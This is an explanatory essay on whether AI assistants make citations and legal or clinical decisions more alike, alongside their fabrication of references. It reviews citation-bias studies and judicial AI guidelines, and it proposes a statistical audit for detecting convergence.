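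Eight human experts completed 53 of the same tasks by choosing papers without writing anything. Their top 12 papers received 18.9% of the citations, almost exactly the 18.7% that random choice would give on those tasks. The models' choices were still concentrated when they also chose papers without writing. However, one person did 41 of the 53 expert tasks, so the result is weak evidence about experts in general. When the limit of ten papers was removed, the models cited 22–27 of the 30 papers and showed no detectable favouritism. Real authors face a much tighter limit because they choose from thousands of papers, but they also have colleagues and their own reading to guide them.

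### Cases between the two

Some filings contain only real citations but show no sign that a lawyer has thought about the case. *AI Slop Filings Show Lawyers Must Do More Than Check Citations* (Bloomberg Law, 2026), written by two American litigators, describes several that they received from opponents. One brief cited real cases but relied on a lawyer's declaration that did not exist. In another dispute, the opponent repeated the authorities from the litigators' own briefs and asserted the opposite conclusion. This is one side's account, and the litigators seem to have inferred the use of AI from the documents.

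A citation checker would pass both. The missing declaration is still a fabrication, and someone who knows the record can find it in a single document. The borrowed authorities are closer to homogenisation, since they give the judge nothing new to consider. The litigators say it is much harder to prove that a lawyer contributed nothing than that a case does not exist. They think such filings may breach existing duties of competence, candour, supervision and independent judgement. Those duties cover a lawyer who did not think, but not one who thought carefully and settled on the assistant's usual argument.

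References can also be real and relevant but concentrated on famous works. In *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4 on 166 machine-learning papers with 3,066 references in total. They hid the references in each introduction and asked GPT-4, without search access, to suggest works to cite in their place. About 64% of the suggested works existed. The median citation count of these real works was 1,326 higher than that of the original references, and a strong bias towards highly cited papers remained after the researchers accounted for year, venue, number of authors and title length.

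The researchers then told GPT-4 which suggestions did not exist and asked it to replace them. The share of real references rose to about 86%, but the new suggestions had almost the same characteristics as the old ones, including the skew towards famous work.

Naser's audit gives some evidence that a model with less of one problem may have more of the other. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano fabricated the smallest shares of their references, and their real references were the most famous, with median citation counts of 1,036 and 1,133. Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated the largest share, and its real references had a median of 362. A model that mostly cites works well covered in its training data will probably invent fewer references and cite more famous ones. Ten models are too few to establish a trade-off, though, and models with search access can look references up.

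In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed each citing sentence from 1,746 language-technology papers and had six models write a replacement with real references. The models chose works that were 1.3 to 4.5 times as highly cited as those in the original sentences. They also used citations less often to express disagreement. About 19% of the original sentences contrasted the cited work with the paper's own or disputed it, compared with 11–17% of the replacements. When the original sentence was critical, 12.5–31.1% of the replacements supported the work they cited.

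Checking that the references exist would not reveal this loss of criticism. However, the test probably exaggerates the loss, because the models saw only the neighbouring sentences and a few details such as the paper's title. An author who tells the assistant what is wrong with an earlier study should get a critical sentence back. The models also cited people further from the authors' circle of collaborators, which may make up for some of the lost variety.

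Researchers do not seem to have carried the models' tendency to suggest famous work directly into their papers. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared authors before and after their abstracts first showed signs of AI writing, using authors without such signs as a control group. Those who adopted AI became 11.9% more likely to cite books, and their references were on average about 0.38 years newer and slightly less cited.

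This is good evidence against assuming that model tests predict published citations, but it doesn't rule out narrowing. The data end in June 2024, and researchers chose whether to use AI. The average fame of cited papers also doesn't measure concentration, since a thousand authors could all start citing the same few recent papers. The study's other comparison depends less on individual choice. After Microsoft added GPT-4 to its Bing search engine in February 2023, people who reached arXiv through Bing began to open newer and less-cited papers, relative to people who came from Google.

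### Whether the less visible harm is worse

Slaw's columnist argues that homogenisation calls for "a heightened vigilance" because it is subtler than fake cases. This is sensible advice about where to look, because opposing lawyers already have a reason to look for fake cases, while nobody gains much by looking for an argument that no one made. An unnoticed harm can also build up for years. Dame Victoria Sharp, a senior English judge, warned in a June 2026 lecture of a "gradual drift" from standardised prompts and summaries to standardised decisions, according to The Justice Gap's *Senior judge warns of dangers of ‘gradual drift’ towards AI justice* (2026).

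The fact that homogenisation is hard to see does not show that it does more damage. A harm may be hard to see because it is spread thinly, because it is small, or because it isn't there. The same reasoning can also support a very different worry. Artigliere, Horrigan and Jones argue in *Force Multiplier?* that fake citations distract from a deeper structural risk, but the risk they mean is that AI will widen the gap between lawyers who use it well and lawyers who don't, which would make the quality of legal work more varied. We cannot tell which of these problems is large from the fact that both are hard to see.

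Fabricated citations are easy to confirm once someone looks, but they aren't always noticed, and most of those submitted to arXiv get past its moderators. No known study provides a common scale for comparing the sizes of the two harms. A fabricated case citation can lose a client their claim or deny a defendant a fair hearing. A narrower range of arguments mostly affects future cases, and it may come with a benefit if more clients now get the strongest argument.

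### An audit for convergence

An institution can find out whether its own decisions are converging. The method below would suit a court, a clinic or a journal:

1. **Have two people assess each case independently.** Two judges could write provisional rulings on the same closed case, or two doctors could recommend treatment from the same anonymised record. Many journals already get two reviews of each paper. Neither assessor should see the other's answer.
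2. **Establish a baseline from before AI use.** If no double assessments exist from that time, recent ones made without AI are the next best thing, although people who have used an assistant for years may already have changed how they think.
3. **Compare similar cases.** If the later cases are easier, people will disagree less whatever tools they use.
4. **Vary access to AI at random, or introduce it in stages.** Both assessors of a case should have the same access, since the aim is to see whether two users agree more than two non-users.
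5. **Record surface form and substance separately.** Wording can be compared by program if the texts are of similar length. For substance, someone who does not know which assessors used AI should record each decision and the reasons it depends on.
6. **Check accuracy wherever there is a right answer.** A later biopsy may settle a diagnosis, for example.

Suppose a clinic has 200 double-assessed cases from before it introduced an assistant and 200 from afterwards. The two doctors disagreed in 30% of the earlier cases and 20% of the later ones. The standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of the difference is:

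√(0.30 × 0.70/200 + 0.20 × 0.80/200) ≈ 0.043

The fall is therefore 10 percentage points, with a standard error of 4.3 and a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 18.4 points. Chance alone is unlikely to explain it, but its true size could be anything from trivial to very large. An audit of this size would miss a real fall of 10 points more than a third of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 5 points, from 30% to 25%, the clinic would need about 1,250 cases in each period.

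The calculation treats the cases as independent. If the same four doctors assessed all of them, one doctor's change of habit could affect dozens of cases, and the true uncertainty would be greater than calculated. A new treatment guideline could also explain the fall. If the clinic had instead given the doctors AI for a random half of the cases in the same period, the arithmetic would have been the same, but the guideline would have affected both halves.

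Even if disagreement clearly fell, the clinic would not know whether the change was good. Suppose each case has two possible diagnoses and a later test shows which was right. The same fall in disagreement could then arise in very different ways.

| | Both doctors right | Doctors disagree | Both doctors wrong | Accuracy of each doctor, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 120 cases | 60 cases | 20 cases | 75% |
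| After, if AI corrects errors | 140 cases | 40 cases | 20 cases | 80% |
| After, if AI spreads errors | 120 cases | 40 cases | 40 cases | 70% |

If AI spreads errors, twice as many patients get the same wrong diagnosis from both doctors, so a second opinion no longer protects them. A clinic that recorded only how often the doctors disagreed could not tell this from an improvement.

When a choice has no right answer, such as how far to respect a patient's wish to leave hospital, the clinic cannot measure accuracy. It would have to look at which recommendations and reasons had become rarer, and decide whether it wanted to keep them. Agreement may also rise in the decisions but not in the reasons, as when two judges both allow subletting but on different grounds. The reverse may also happen.

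Checking the references in 200 court filings is much simpler. It needs no baseline, second assessor or control group, so a court could start immediately. If 2% of filings contained a fabricated citation, a careful check would find four on average, and would have only about a 2% chance of finding none. Finding four would suggest a rate of roughly 0.5% to 5%. Even without a more precise figure, the court could still order each of the four lawyers to correct the filing.

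The clinic has no such list. If AI caused the whole fall in disagreement, the doctors would have disagreed on about 20 more of the 200 later cases without it, but nobody can say which 20.

### What existing rules cover

Most professional rules address errors that an individual can find in a document. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) lists guidance from the American Bar Association and several US states that tells lawyers to understand what generative AI can and cannot do before using it for clients. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) sorts a lawyer's duties into knowing how reliable a tool is for the task, checking its output in proportion to the risk, and reviewing and certifying the result. A lawyer who cannot check everything may, for instance, decline the task, use AI only for the parts that can be checked, or redo the work by hand.

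A lawyer could fulfil all of these duties and still file the same argument as everyone else. The duties could be extended to cover one-sided advice, but individual lawyers can't check for sameness because they can't see what a thousand others have filed.

Rules for judges have a similar focus. According to UK Human Rights Blog (2025), UK guidance warns judges that AI answers may be inaccurate, incomplete, misleading or biased. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI* compares rules from many jurisdictions and finds three common themes: judges must not delegate decisions to AI, they should keep confidential information out of public tools, and some must disclose their use of AI.

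Some of these rules could protect variety without being designed to. New South Wales forbids judges to use generative AI to formulate their reasons, or even to proofread judgments. If judges comply, the ban should prevent AI drafting from making their judgments more alike, though they would also lose any benefit from AI.

Disclosure rules affect whether outside researchers can tell which judgments involved AI. Colombia requires judges and court staff to disclose whether, how and with which tools they used AI in a decision. Judges in England and Wales generally need not describe how they used AI in preparing a judgment, and those in New Zealand need not disclose their use of a chatbot. An outside researcher studying either of these court systems would have to guess which judgments to compare, although a court could keep confidential records for its own audit.

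The *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025), from the Council of Europe's European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ), come closest to a monitoring scheme that could detect both harms. They recommend automatic checks of legal citations, which address fabrication directly. They also recommend introducing AI in phases, with pilots, regular audits and a way to reverse course. In the second phase, courts should compare work done with and without AI for efficiency, test for bias in decisions and study how people use the tools.

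A court that followed this advice would already have the two groups it needs for a convergence audit, and would only have to add a second, independent assessment of some cases. But CEPEJ does not set out a test for convergence, and it mostly treats consistency as something to protect. It suggests, for example, that AI could identify similar claims for courts to resolve uniformly. It also recommends that judges should be able to opt out of AI suggestions and should not have to justify departing from them, which may help to preserve independent reasoning.

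UNESCO's guidelines for courts recommend periodic assessments of how judicial staff use AI, to prevent misuse and detect possible negative effects, according to Marval's *UNESCO Sets Guidelines for AI Use in Courts*. A loss of variety could count as a negative effect, but a court would have to decide to look for it. From December 2027, the Council of Europe notes, the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems, which may include some that courts use, to be assessed for their effect on fundamental rights. Such an assessment should consider a litigant who loses because of an invented case, but unless assessors look for a loss of variety, they could easily overlook a hundred litigants who each receive a defensible decision for the same reason.
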